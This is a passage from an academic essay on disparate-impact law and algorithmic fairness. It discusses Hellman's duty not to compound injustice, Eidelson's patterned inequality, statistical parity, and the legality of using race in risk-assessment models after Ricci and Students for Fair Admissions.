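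Duke Power's diploma rule had a similar effect in a state where far fewer black men than white men had finished high school. In *Bottlenecks* (2014), the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin uses "bottleneck" to mean a narrow place through which people must pass to reach a wide range of good jobs and other opportunities. Disparate-impact law can widen bottlenecks because an employer must drop a requirement it cannot justify.

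In *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that such a disparity is always an injustice. He argues that a disadvantage in getting one benefit is not unjust if the overall distribution of benefits and burdens is just. He also objects that justice concerns individuals rather than the group averages used to identify indirect discrimination. A white man who grew up poor and left school at 14 may have had no better chance of a diploma than his black neighbour, but he belongs to a group that the rule favours on average. Finally, he argues that indirect discrimination could be unjust in itself only if justice required strict equality. A strict egalitarian would have to see something good in closing Duke Power's better jobs to everyone, because this would remove the disparity even though it would help nobody.

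A defender of the law can accept much of this. Lippert-Rasmussen claims only that indirect discrimination is not *necessarily* unjust, and few people would call the overall distribution in North Carolina in 1965 just. The law also does more for the white neighbour than it seems to. When a court strikes down a diploma rule, the employer has to drop it for every applicant, and about two-thirds of the state's white men had no diploma either. It is harder to explain why Duke Power, or any employer, should bear the burden of bad schools that somebody else ran.

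### The duty not to compound injustice

A paper mill in Bogalusa, Louisiana, used to keep black workers in separate and worse jobs. When it opened the other jobs to them, it still based promotions on time spent in those jobs, so black workers stayed behind white workers who had joined the mill later. In *Local 189, United Papermakers v. United States* (1969), a federal appeals court held that a system that carries earlier discrimination into the present is itself discrimination, except where safety and efficiency require it. Hellman revived and generalised this idea in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2017), arguing that everyone has a duty to avoid compounding injustice, whether or not they took part in the original wrong.

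In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) says that someone compounds an injustice by both adding to the harm it did and taking the injustice, or its effects, as a reason for doing so. She points out that the word "compound" covers both elements, since a compound is a mixture and to compound a problem is to make it worse.

In her main example, prisoners who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend, and a parole board counts the abuse against them. The board's prediction is accurate. But the abuse helped make the prisoner dangerous, and the board now treats it as a reason to keep him locked up, so he suffers a second time from what someone else did to him.

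The second element explains why someone can add to a victim's losses without compounding the injustice. Eidelson recounts Hellman's example of a shopkeeper who is struggling after a robbery. If a competitor opens down the street, the robbery will cost the shopkeeper more than it otherwise would have. But the competitor compounds the injustice only if the robbery, or the shopkeeper's resulting weakness, was a reason for opening there.

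Other reasons can outweigh the duty. Suppose 200 of 1,000 prisoners suffered abuse, and 40% of those 200 would reoffend if released, compared with 25% of the other 800. The board releases anyone whose risk is below 30%. If it asks about abuse, all 200 stay in prison, including 120 who would not have reoffended. If it stops asking, everyone's estimated risk is 28%, so the board releases them all, and 80 more people reoffend. Releasing the 200 might be justified if those 80 people would shoplift, but not if they would commit rape.

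Deleting the question could also backfire. If the board released only people whose risk was below 27%, deleting the question would keep all 1,000 in prison, including the 800 the board would otherwise have released. The board would do better to keep the information but not hold it against the victims, for example by treating them as if their risk were 25%.

Hellman applies the duty to private businesses as well as the state. A life insurer knows that Amy, whose partner beat her, is more likely than other women to die in the coming year, and wants to charge her more. Hellman thinks the insurer should charge her the ordinary price and spread the cost over all its customers. She recognises that an insurer that did this alone would lose customers to its competitors, so it may take a law to make the duty bearable. By one count she cites, 42 states have forbidden at least some kinds of insurance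 discrimination against victims of domestic violence.

Hellman distinguishes this duty from the more familiar duties to help build a just society and to compensate people for wrongs one has committed or profited from. An employer who has met both of those still has a reason to hesitate before rejecting Aliyah, whose skills are weak because the state underfunded her school. The employer also has good reasons to prefer skilled workers, and Hellman allows that the duty may make a difference only for applicants who are slightly less skilled than their competitors. The duty also does not require anyone to stay with a violent partner whose own parents were violent, though she thinks that history might count in favour of giving the partner time to get help.

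Applying the duty to software raises the question of how to share its burden fairly. *Algorithmic fairness: challenges to building an effective regulatory regime* suggests that it may be one-sided to make developers alone correct disparities that a long history of racial oppression produced, and that collective political action is likely to work better. Hellman's duty is less demanding than the one that paper criticises. It requires a lender to give some weight to the fact that refusing a loan will extend the effects of past discrimination, but not to undo those effects.

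### Knowing when a decision compounds an injustice

A lender can rarely trace one applicant's low income to a particular wrong. Hellman replies that people always have to act on the best evidence they have, and that the reason to hesitate grows stronger the more likely injustice is to explain the applicant's position. This reasoning connects the duty she describes, which concerns individuals, with disparate impact, which concerns groups. If black applicants score lower on a test largely because of unequal schooling, any particular black applicant who fails it is more likely to be a victim of that inequality.

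Alabama's height rule is a standard case of disparate impact, but it did not compound an injustice, because nobody's wrongdoing made women shorter than men. According to Eidelson, Hellman accepts that not every case of disparate impact compounds an injustice. She also thinks that a full commitment to the duty would favour broader protection against disparate impact than American law provides. She can still explain why courts treat explicit racial classifications more severely, because in her view they often demean people as well as compounding injustice.

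Switching to other data may not help a lender who wants to observe the duty. Hellman imagines Darnell, who earns less than he should because employers have discriminated against him. A lender's new model judges applicants by credit history, health and marital status instead of income. But low pay may have damaged Darnell's credit and his marriage prospects, and the stress of discrimination may have damaged his health. Hellman thinks machine learning could find predictors less affected by injustice, but only if developers deliberately look for them.

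### When the records are wrong

The parole board's information about abuse is true, but arrest records may misstate who commits crimes. If 30% of Greens and 30% of Blues commit an offence, and the police catch half of the Green offenders but only a quarter of the Blue ones, the arrest rates will be 15% and 7.5%, and Greens will look twice as dangerous as Blues. Accurate records would remove this difference, but they would not change what childhood abuse predicts.

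Measurement error, the gap between what a record shows and what its user wants to know, is often innocent, but it becomes a moral problem when it is larger for one group than for another, particularly if injustice caused the difference. One example is the ratings by biased managers that Barocas and Selbst described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder case. Researchers found that a facial recognition tool did worse on women partly because its developers had trained it on photographs of celebrities. Famous women wear more make-up than other women, so the tool had learned to treat make-up as a sign of being female. Whether the tool's worse performance on women is unfair or only a mistake may depend on whether the beauty standards behind it are unjust, or on how much harm the errors do.

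The usual remedy is to measure something else. Hellman reports that Mayson would have risk tools count only arrests for serious violent crime, which Mayson considers more reliable than other arrests. Sometimes the problem is the choice of what to predict. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a tool that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. The tool predicted the cost of each patient's treatment, which tended to be lower for black patients than for equally ill white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of selected patients who were black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

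Hellman counts reliance on unjustly distorted records as another way to compound injustice, but she warns that researchers who concentrate on it will miss the other half of the problem. A tool that treats people with the same true risk alike will still count Amy's beatings against her. Mayson likewise argues that the deep source of racial inequality in risk assessment is prediction itself, because every prediction uses the past to guess the future. A county that discovers it has been overestimating black defendants' offending should correct its estimates, and it can justify doing so without weighing public safety against justice. If the estimates are right, the county faces the harder task of weighing the two, as the parole board does.

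### Patterned inequality

Eidelson agrees with Hellman that accurate predictions can be objectionable, but he objects to their future effects on society, whereas Hellman objects to what has already happened to a particular person. He calls inequality "patterned" when it follows a socially important trait such as race or sex. Two countries might have equally large gaps between rich and poor, but if most of the poor people in one are black, that country will have problems that the other does not.

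Some unintended disparities come from self-confirming stereotypes. If fewer black workers have a certain skill, employers who cannot easily observe the skill will judge by race. Black workers who expect this have less reason to acquire the skill, so the difference persists or grows. Segregation makes this worse, because people find jobs and learn skills through those around them, and one person's bad luck damages the prospects of friends and relatives. Stigma also affects how outsiders respond to a group's problems. Eidelson contrasts the American response to crack cocaine in black communities with the response to opioids in white ones.

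Even perfect predictions would not stop disadvantage from passing from parents to children. If an employer knew exactly which applicants would perform best and hired only them, people with worse schools and poorer parents would still get fewer of the jobs, and their children would start further behind. Eidelson argues that real predictions widen the disparity, because future high performers from a disadvantaged group tend to have less in common with past high performers. A tool that selects the applicants it rates most likely to succeed will overlook many of these future high performers.

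On this view, bans on disparate treatment, bans on disparate impact and affirmative action partly serve the same purpose, since each can bring more members of disadvantaged groups into good positions. Eidelson holds that the case for breaking up the pattern would be equally strong if the pattern had arisen innocently.

One could object that this makes rejected applicants a means to somebody else's end. Eidelson accepts that, on his account, the law gives black applicants rights because their advancement improves the pattern, and gives nothing to other people who are just as badly off. He also thinks that some discrimination wrongs its victims by disrespecting them, and that we generally have reason not to make life worse for people who are badly off through no fault of their own. But he denies that anti-discrimination law needs to rest on a personal wrong.

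His account also depends on a policy's effects. If a bank relaxed its standards to lend to more black applicants and many of them lost their homes, the pattern might get worse, and Eidelson's reasoning would favour the stricter standards despite the larger disparity. Hellman's duty depends less on such forecasts about society as a whole. The two accounts also differ on which cases are objectionable.

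| Case | Compounds an injustice | Adds to patterned inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Parole board counts childhood abuse, which is equally common in every group | Yes | No |
| Height rule keeps women out of jobs as prison guards | No | Yes |
| Employer's test excludes black applicants who went to underfunded schools | Yes | Yes |

Someone who thinks the parole board does wrong even in the first row needs something besides Eidelson's main argument.

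### Whether compounding is a separate wrong

Eidelson replies that other concerns explain the unease about Hellman's cases. The abused prisoner and Amy are badly off through no fault of their own, and burdening people like them is generally worse than burdening people who are doing well. He calls this concern prioritarian regard. It doesn't depend on whether the earlier harm was a wrong or an accident, or on whether the new burden is connected to that harm.

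Two cases show how Hellman's duty differs from concern for the worse off. Suppose Amy inherits a fortune that leaves her better off than almost everyone, but the insurer still charges her more because of the beatings. Another woman, whose partner also beat her, is poor, and the insurer charges her more because of an unrelated heart condition. Hellman's duty applies to the first charge, and concern for the worse off applies to the second. Lippert-Rasmussen's position is close to Eidelson's but keeps a role for injustice. He argues in *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?* that a duty not to harm people who are already *unjustly* worse off explains our intuitions better, perhaps together with a duty not to implicate ourselves in injustice. Anyone who still objects to charging the rich Amy more has some reason to side with Hellman.

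Eidelson offers a second explanation for that reaction. An insurer who treats domestic violence as just another pricing variable seems to accept the violence, and Eidelson thinks this message is what offends people. He points out that the same unease arises when no earlier injury is made worse. He imagines an employer who rejects a wealthy woman recently arrived from Africa because black applicants have, on average, weaker qualifications. She has suffered little racial injustice, and the employer has not compounded any wrong against her, yet the rejection is troubling in the same way.

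If the message is what matters, the objection should disappear when the decision-maker makes no use of the injustice. Eidelson changes the parole case so that the board asks nothing about childhood and instead gives a personality test that predicts violence. A prisoner fails the test because of traits he developed through abuse. The board would care about those traits even in a world without child abuse, and it treats him like every other prisoner with the same result. Eidelson thinks this prisoner has no special complaint. This matters for algorithms because many of their predictors, such as criminal records and employment histories, would also be useful in a just society.

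Hellman, by contrast, thinks the employer who rejects Aliyah is partly responsible for extending the harm done by unjustly bad schools. The employer cares only about skills, but it chose which skills to require and how much weight to give them, knowing that some applicants had attended such schools. In a published reply that Eidelson quotes, Hellman maintained that compounding injustice is wrong regardless of what it expresses, and suggested that she and Eidelson may simply have different intuitions on this point.

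The personality test is a problem for both of them. If using it freed the board from the duty, a board could escape criticism by measuring the damage that abuse did instead of asking about the abuse, and the same prisoner would stay in prison. But suppose another prisoner has the same traits because of a brain injury from a fall. It is hard to see why the board should be more reluctant to detain the first man than the second. Hellman considers Brett, whose father and brother are in prison, and allows that there may also be a reason not to compound misfortune. If misfortune counted as much as injustice, though, her duty would have little to do with complicity in wrongdoing and would be closer to a general concern for people who are badly off.

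Lippert-Rasmussen's *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World* argues that decisions that rely on algorithms rarely violate some versions of the duty not to compound injustice. A narrow version might forbid only treating the injustice itself as a reason, so a judge who reads a risk score of 8 may not violate it, because she may know nothing about the defendant's childhood. Lippert-Rasmussen also argues that someone can compound an injustice without disrespecting anyone, and that in such cases a separate duty of proportionality fully explains whatever is wrong. Hellman's broader version of the duty avoids the first problem because it also covers the immediate effects of an injustice, but Eidelson finds that version the least plausible.

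### Unequal base rates and statistical parity

If an accurate prediction can be objectionable, so can the unequal results it produces, and this gives statistical parity a moral case it otherwise lacks. The standard objection to statistical parity is that even a perfect predictor would violate it. Suppose 60 of 100 Blues and 40 of 100 Greens could do a job well. An employer with 100 places who knew which people were capable would hire exactly those 100. To satisfy parity, the employer would have to hire 50 from each group, turning away 10 capable Blues in favour of 10 Greens who could not do the job well.

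Eidelson's selector who sees the future is in effect a reply to this objection, which assumes that nobody can complain about a perfectly accurate selection. He thinks a society that already has patterned inequality can complain. But the 10 capable Blues still lose jobs, and if the 10 Greens fail conspicuously, they may strengthen the stereotypes he wants to weaken.

Another argument for parity begins with the base rates. Perhaps only 40 Greens can do the job because the city neglected their schools, or perhaps 60 can and the employer's records are wrong. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021) examine this argument in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*. They start from earlier work that contrasts two outlooks, one that takes recorded differences between groups at face value and one that assumes the groups are fundamentally alike. The natural moral version of the second outlook is that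 a decision-maker must satisfy statistical parity if and only if the differences in predictive features, such as school grades that predict success at university, come from unjust social conditions or measurement error.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi reject this as a general rule. They give counterexamples and conclude that the justice or injustice of the differences cannot settle the matter alone. If a factory has illegally poisoned the Greens' water, their higher rate of kidney disease is unjust, but that is a reason for a clinic to treat a larger share of Greens than of Blues, because equal shares would leave sick Greens without treatment. Conversely, a city might want equal shares of two neighbourhoods on a citizens' panel because both should have a say, even if one has more people with relevant experience and no injustice caused the difference.

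Parity also permits levelling down. The employer could satisfy it by hiring the 40 capable Greens and only 40 of the 60 capable Blues, leaving 20 places empty. No Green would gain a job. Defenders of parity therefore need to treat it as one consideration among several, or as a presumption that a decision-maker can rebut. They also need to say which group they want to help and how.

### The case against liability

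The law professor Gail Heriot objects even to presuming that disparate impact is illegal. Her article *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal* (2020) argues that groups defined by sex, race, religion or national origin differ on average in almost everything that interests an employer, including education, experience, physical strength and command of English. Nearly every job requirement therefore disadvantages some protected group, and employers can never be sure that a requirement is lawful until a court has approved it. Since the government cannot challenge every such requirement, officials have wide discretion over which employers to pursue.

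Chance can also produce apparent disparities. If an employer's requirement made no real difference to any group, and someone ran 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, the probability that at least one would show a statistically significant disparity would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The second part of the case is the worry that employers will balance by race to avoid lawsuits, which the Office of Legal Counsel also raised. Suppose proving that a hiring test predicts performance would cost $200,000. If the employer keeps the test without proof, it has a 10% chance of losing a lawsuit that would cost $1 million, an expected cost of $100,000. Quietly hiring by race to keep the numbers even would cost $50,000 in lost productivity. The employer's cheapest option is then to discriminate by race, which Title VII was supposed to end. The people who lose jobs as a result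 are individuals too, and they may have done nothing to cause the disparity.

Part of the answer is that "presumptively illegal" overstates the employer's burden. A worker has to identify a practice and show a disparity too large to attribute to chance, and a court should account for how many comparisons were made to find it. Many requirements are also easy to defend. A hospital can justify requiring its surgeons to have medical licences without an expensive study. Heriot's complaint about uncertainty is strongest for tests that may or may not predict performance, which are harder to defend.

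Whether employers balance by race depends on the risks on both sides. Rejected white applicants can sue for disparate treatment. If hiring by race also carried a 10% chance of losing a $1 million lawsuit, its expected cost would rise to $150,000, and the employer would do better to keep the test unchanged. Quiet balancing is admittedly hard to prove, but an employer can often reduce a disparity without considering any applicant's race, as Evolv did by dropping commuting distance from its model, or as Alabama could have done by testing strength instead of height.

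Hellman and Eidelson could also deny that all disparities matter equally. If a laboratory requires a physics degree and the rule happens to disadvantage white applicants relative to Asian American ones, it probably does not compound an injustice against the white applicants or deepen a pattern that keeps white people down, so neither account gives a court much reason to interfere. This answers the charge that everything becomes suspect, but Title VII also protects white people and men, so the two accounts support a narrower law than the one Congress wrote. A statute that gave disparate-impact claims only to some races would classify people by race and have to survive strict scrutiny.

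## Whether the law allows race inside an algorithm

Strict scrutiny is also an obstacle for a developer who wants to reduce disparities by including race as an input to a model. In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) surveyed the risk tools commonly used in American criminal justice and found that all of them exclude race, as most lawyers assume they must. Hellman thinks this assumption is too broad, and that a model that includes race can be both more accurate and fairer.

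### When the same fact predicts differently

Her main example comes from Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who suggested that housing might predict reoffending less well for minority defendants than for white ones. In the example, unstable housing predicts reoffending among Blues but not among Greens.

| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| Stable housing | 40 people, of whom 18 would reoffend (45%) | 60 people, of whom 12 would reoffend (20%) |
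| Unstable housing | 60 people, of whom 27 would reoffend (45%) | 40 people, of whom 26 would reoffend (65%) |

A court considers a needless detention as bad as a mistaken release, so it detains anyone whose estimated risk is above 50%. It could use any of three models.

| Model | Estimated risk | Detained | Harmless people detained | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores housing and group | 41.5% for everyone | Nobody | None | 83 |
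| Uses housing but not group | 30% if stable, 53% if unstable | 60 Greens, 40 Blues | 33 of 55 Greens, 14 of 62 Blues | 77 |
| Uses housing for Blues only | 45% for all Greens; 20% or 65% for Blues | 40 Blues | 14 of 62 Blues | 71 |

The second model pools the two groups and rates everyone with unstable housing at 53%, which is too high for the Greens and too low for the Blues. The third avoids 33 needless detentions of Greens but releases 27 Greens who would reoffend. According to Corbett-Davies and colleagues, developers commonly drop a trait like this for everyone, which produces the most mistakes in this example.

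However, greater accuracy does not always help the Greens. If the court lowered its threshold to 40%, it would detain the same people as before under the second model, but all 100 Greens under the third. The third model would still be better by the court's own standard. At that threshold, a mistaken release counts as 1.5 needless detentions, so the second model's errors about Greens equal 33 + 18 × 1.5 = 60 needless detentions, compared with 55 for the third.

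Hellman gives two other examples. If police patrol black neighbourhoods more heavily, an arrest for selling drugs may be weaker evidence about a black defendant's future conduct than about a white one's. A social network that treats unusual names as a sign of fake accounts will wrongly reject many Native Americans, because unique names are common in some of their cultures.

### Different cut-offs and different tracks

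An algorithm could use race to set a different cut-off for each group, but Hellman concedes that this would probably fail strict scrutiny. For employment tests, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs by race.

Hellman defends a second approach, in which race decides only which other facts the model considers. The model would consider housing for white defendants but not for black defendants, and would apply the same cut-off to both. In one sense this still treats the races alike, because every defendant is judged only by facts that are relevant for people of that defendant's race. She argues from two lower-court cases that this may not be disparate treatment at all.

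In *Morales v. Daley* (2000), people who objected to having to state their race on the census or face a fine asked a federal court in Texas to apply strict scrutiny. The court upheld the questions because collecting information about race is not the same as using it to treat people differently. Hellman infers that a racial classification is disparate treatment only if it has a proximate, or fairly direct, effect. Census answers influence voting districts and public spending, but those effects are remote.

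The second case began in 1992, when a man attacked a 77-year-old woman in a house near Oneonta, New York. She saw only his hand and forearm, but told the police that he was black and had cut his hand. The police tried to question every black male student at the local college, and then stopped more than 200 nonwhite people in the town to check their hands. In *Brown v. City of Oneonta* (2000), a federal appeals court held that this was not a racial classification, because the police were following a victim's description and would have done so whatever the attacker's race. Hellman draws a second principle from the case, that relying on a generalisation is disparate treatment only if the generalisation is about a racial group. Racial profiling relies on a generalisation about black people, but the police in Oneonta relied on one about witnesses, that their descriptions are usually worth following.

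She thinks the tracks satisfy both principles. Race affects a defendant's score only through the choice of predictors. The generalisation is about what unstable housing indicates, given a person's race, not about race itself.

Hellman concludes only that the question is open. The Supreme Court has never ruled on either practice. It declined to review *Oneonta* and a similar case in which police in Charlottesville, Virginia, asked young black men for DNA samples while looking for a rapist. Hellman also warns that she is looking for a consistent rationale in decisions that may not have one.

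The analogy with the census is weak, because a census answer does not change how an official treats the person who gave it, whereas a defendant's race changes that defendant's score on the tracks. In the housing example, a Green and a Blue who both have stable housing get scores of 45% and 20%, though they differ only in their group. The Greens' score is the average for Greens, which looks very much like a generalisation about a racial group. A designer could avoid that by giving Greens the average for everyone, 41.5%, but would lose some of the accuracy that justified the tracks.

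The suspect description is a closer parallel, but it was evidence about one man who had committed one crime. According to Hellman, Huq argues that a model trained on past cases resembles a suspect description because both rest on historical facts about crime. That argument is too broad, since a police force could use it to defend racial profiling.

In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted accuracy as a reason to consider sex, holding that if including gender makes COMPAS more accurate, ["it serves the interests of institutions and defendants, rather than a discriminatory purpose"]. The decision gives limited support for racial tracks because the case concerned due process and sex, not equal protection and race.

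### The dispute over *Ricci*

Developers also worry about changing a model after seeing its results by race, even if race is not one of its inputs. The worry comes from *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a case about firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. In 2003 the city held exams for promotion to lieutenant and captain, and the results left no black candidate eligible for immediate promotion. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit and threw the results out. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4 under Title VII. It held that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment, which the city could justify only with a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact.

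Barocas and Selbst read *Ricci* as forbidding an employer to alter a hiring model for racial reasons once it is in use. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll and his co-authors also expect courts to treat corrections to an algorithm's results as the Supreme Court treated New Haven's decision. Pauline Kim reads *Ricci* more narrowly, as concerning harm to identifiable people, and thinks employers may still revise an algorithm for future applicants. Hellman agrees with Kim, arguing that the firefighters had spent months and considerable money preparing for a test that the city then cancelled, whereas nobody has relied on a model that an employer has not yet used. She adds that Justice Kennedy, who wrote the *Ricci* opinion, had earlier approved of considering racial mix when choosing sites for new schools, so he can hardly have meant that awareness of race is unlawful in itself.

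Nachbar thinks both sides treat two decisions as one. An employer that dislikes a model's results first rejects the old model and then adopts a new one. Rejecting the old model is usually safe, since it affects everyone and applicants rarely have a right to any particular test. Adopting the new one is riskier, because if the employer chooses it to reach a particular racial balance, applicants whom the new model rejects can sue for disparate treatment. Nachbar allows an employer to hope for balanced results but not to aim at them, and he criticises Kim for using the word "change", which obscures the second decision.

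This correction is useful, but hoping is hard to distinguish from aiming when a developer builds software. A developer may train dozens of versions, compare their accuracy and racial results, and choose one. Nachbar points out that this process leaves a record of the original model and every alteration, so a court could see race-conscious tuning that would stay hidden in a manager's judgement. But Title VII also requires employers to adopt a less discriminatory alternative when one serves their purpose. If choosing a model partly because its disparity is smaller were always disparate treatment, employers could violate the statute by making a choice it requires. That is a strong reason to read *Ricci* as Kim and Hellman do, at least when the replacement model predicts as well as the original.

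White applicants who object to such tuning can now get to trial more easily in some courts. Several appeals courts used to require employees from majority groups to produce extra evidence that their employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement.

The narrow reading of *Ricci* does not make the tracks themselves lawful. Nachbar thinks Title VII largely rules out using race inside a hiring model to correct racial bias, and that under the Supreme Court's affirmative action cases, courts would apply strict scrutiny to governments that do so.

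### After *Students for Fair Admissions*

The case law has since become stricter. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It found that the universities' goals were too vague to measure and that their programmes relied on racial stereotypes. It also reasoned that when places are limited, favouring some applicants disadvantages others.

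The decision left in place the cases on census questions and suspect descriptions, so Hellman's distinction survives in principle. But the Court applied strict scrutiny even though the universities had treated race as one factor among many. A state that adopted racial tracks could not expect to avoid strict scrutiny merely because race played a small part in the score.

The Court's remarks about stereotypes are a greater difficulty. The Court allowed universities to consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected his or her life, but only as evidence about that applicant. The tracks assume that housing has the same significance for every black defendant. Yang and Dobbie quote Eidelson's opposing argument that respecting people as individuals may require attention to race, because race can affect what a person's record reveals about them. His philosophical argument is good, and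 the drug-arrest example illustrates it, but it is hard to reconcile with the Court's opinion.

If strict scrutiny did apply, the state would have one advantage over Harvard, because it can measure predictive accuracy, but it would still need a compelling interest. Apart from diversity in education, the Court found only two such interests in its precedents: remedying specific, identified discrimination, and preventing imminent dangers in prisons, such as a race riot. A modest improvement in predicting who will reoffend fits neither. Hellman's claim about tracks has weakened more than any of her other legal claims from 2020.

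Hellman reasoned that governments could adopt neutral measures to help a disadvantaged group because the Court had repeatedly told universities to try neutral methods before turning to race. The 2023 decision did not say whether governments may still do this, but three justices in the majority wrote separate opinions suggesting that they may. Justice Gorsuch, for instance, observed that Harvard could nearly reproduce its racial mix by favouring poor applicants half as much as it favoured recruited athletes, and by ending preferences for the children of donors, alumni and faculty.

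Hellman's *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means* (2024) addresses this difficulty by arguing that equal protection contains two separate rules, one against treating people differently by race and one against acting with intent to harm. On this view, two universities can both use a neutral trait for a racial purpose and differ in whether they violate the Constitution. One that rejects applicants from certain ZIP codes to exclude black students violates it by breaking the second rule. One that admits the top tenth of every high school class, partly to include more black students, breaks neither rule, because it does not classify anyone by race or intend harm. Hellman warns that if every intention to change a racial outcome were suspect, strict scrutiny would also apply to a city that funded birth attendants to reduce deaths among black mothers.

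The answer works well for birth attendants, since helping black mothers takes nothing from anyone else, but it is less secure where places are limited. Thomas Jefferson High School in Virginia dropped its entrance exam and reserved places for the best students from each middle school. Asian American students' share of offers fell from about 73% to 54%. A school board that wants more black and Hispanic students in a class of fixed size knows that other students will lose places, and opponents will call that an intent to exclude. Under *Feeney*, knowing about the loss is not enough to prove intent, but a judge may doubt that the aim of including some students is separate from the aim of excluding others.

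A federal appeals court upheld the Virginia policy in 2023, partly because Asian American students made up about 49% of applicants and still received a larger share of the offers. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2024. According to Law360's *Supreme Court To Tackle Admissions Bias Circuit Split*, the justices declined two such cases after the Harvard decision before agreeing to hear one in October 2026.

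That case concerns four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. Pupils enter a lottery if they do well enough in standardised tests, but those at more affluent schools, where Asian American pupils are concentrated, need higher scores (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). The lower courts dismissed the parents' lawsuit because Asian American pupils still made up a larger share of those admitted than of those who applied. The Supreme Court will decide whether people who say that a neutral policy targets their group must show that it harmed the group disproportionately.

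The county's lottery in effect sets different cut-offs for richer and poorer schools instead of for different races. A lender could do something similar with neighbourhoods. If the parents win, a public agency that chooses one neutral model over another because it narrows a racial gap may have to defend its motives in court, even if each group's share of those selected is at least as large as its share of applicants. The Court could also rule only on the question of proof, without deciding whether seeking diversity is an unlawful purpose. Until it rules, Hellman's claim about neutral measures is less certain than it was in 2020, but nobody has refuted it.

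Checking a model's results remains the safest use of race. Yunsieg Kim and Jacob Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that existing disparate-impact law suits algorithms better than it suits human managers. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million women could not sue together because thousands of managers had made their own decisions about pay and promotion, and no single practice connected those decisions. A model applies one set of criteria to everyone, and an auditor can run it again with different inputs. In the *Mobley* case, the judge described Workday's system as a "unified policy". On Kim and Eisler's view, the main obstacle is that claimants cannot get the data. An auditor needs to know people's race to compare the results, but the model does not, so this use of race resembles the census.

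Kim and Eisler acknowledge that the 2023 decision, *Callais* and the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion are obstacles to their argument, though they note that a later administration can overrule the Office's opinion. Their argument also helps only people who can bring a disparate-impact claim, and most defendants scored by COMPAS cannot.

### Race in building a model but not in applying it

Yang, a law professor, and Dobbie, an economist, propose something between an audit and a track. They begin with the problem that a model that leaves race out will partly reconstruct it. In their invented data on 100 defendants, a model that includes race finds that a criminal record raises the chance of missing a court date by 54.1 percentage points, and that being black raises it by 33.0. When they remove race, the weight on a criminal record rises to 70.7. In general,

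weight without race = weight with race + (effect of race × difference in share black),

where the last term compares people who have a record with people who do not. Here that difference is about 50 points, and half of 33.0 is roughly the extra 16.6. Yang and Dobbie call this extra weight a proxy effect, since it penalises people with a record partly because more of them are black.

They offer two ways to remove it. The first, "colorblinding inputs", includes race when calculating the weights, so that a record gets its proper weight of 54.1, but then uses the same average value for race when scoring every defendant. The second, "minorities as whites", calculates the weights from white defendants alone and applies them to everyone. Under either method, two defendants who differ only in race get the same score.

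Like Hellman, Yang and Dobbie cite *Morales* and *Oneonta* to defend their methods. The census analogy suits their methods better than hers, because under theirs a defendant's race never affects that defendant's own score. They see legal problems with a model that weights the same facts differently by race, which is close to what Hellman's tracks do. An opponent could still object that the developer sorts people by race while building the model and that this changes some defendants' scores.

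Yang and Dobbie tested the methods on New York City data from November 2008 to November 2013. The sample contained 264,379 cases of black and white men whom judges had released before trial. Black defendants made up 76% of the cases. They missed court in 16% of their cases, while white defendants missed court in 10% of theirs. The inputs included age, current charge, past convictions and past missed court dates, and all were correlated with race. Yang and Dobbie then simulated releasing the half of the defendants with the lowest predicted risk.

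| Model | Black share of those released | Share of those released who missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Race included as an input | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Race left out | 69.5% | 8.38% |
| Colorblinding inputs | 70.4% | 8.40% |
| Minorities as whites | 70.3% | 8.42% |

The model that included race was the most accurate, but only by a few hundredths of a point, and including race reduced black defendants' share of the releases by almost six points. This counts against Hellman's hope that using race will make predictions fairer as well as more accurate. The model in the top row adds the same amount to every black defendant's predicted risk, so it is not quite a system of tracks. But Yang and Dobbie expect that letting the weights differ by race would usually widen the disparities further if black defendants are statistically riskier.

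Yang and Dobbie's own methods improve on leaving race out by less than a point, and the advantage shrinks as judges release more people. With 70% released, the second method does slightly worse than leaving race out. They estimate that if half of all defendants were released, the first method would have released about 3,500 more black defendants citywide than the usual approach, with 76 more missed appearances. Those totals match the differences in the table multiplied by all 379,048 cases with a bail hearing. Only half of those defendants would be released, so the gain should be closer to 1,700, with about 40 more missed appearances.

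The small differences in accuracy also reflect how poorly all of these models predict. Even with race included, the inputs explained less than 5% of the variation in who missed court. The data also exclude defendants whom judges kept in jail, who might have behaved differently. More complex models may need a modified method. Talia Gillis, a legal scholar, found that a program that selects its own inputs may select race in one sample but not in the next, which makes the first correction unstable. Yang and Dobbie reply that developers can remove the influence of race from each input before the program sees it, though they accept that this needs more research.

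Neither method would solve the housing problem Hellman began with. Colorblinding would put the risk of reoffending for people with unstable housing at about 53%, as the model without group membership did, and treating Greens as Blues would put it at 65%. In both cases the court would still detain the same 60 Greens. The methods stop housing from serving as a sign of group membership, but they cannot account for unstable housing predicting reoffending only among Blues. To do that, the model has to use the defendant's group when it calculates the score.

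## How the reasons given select a measure

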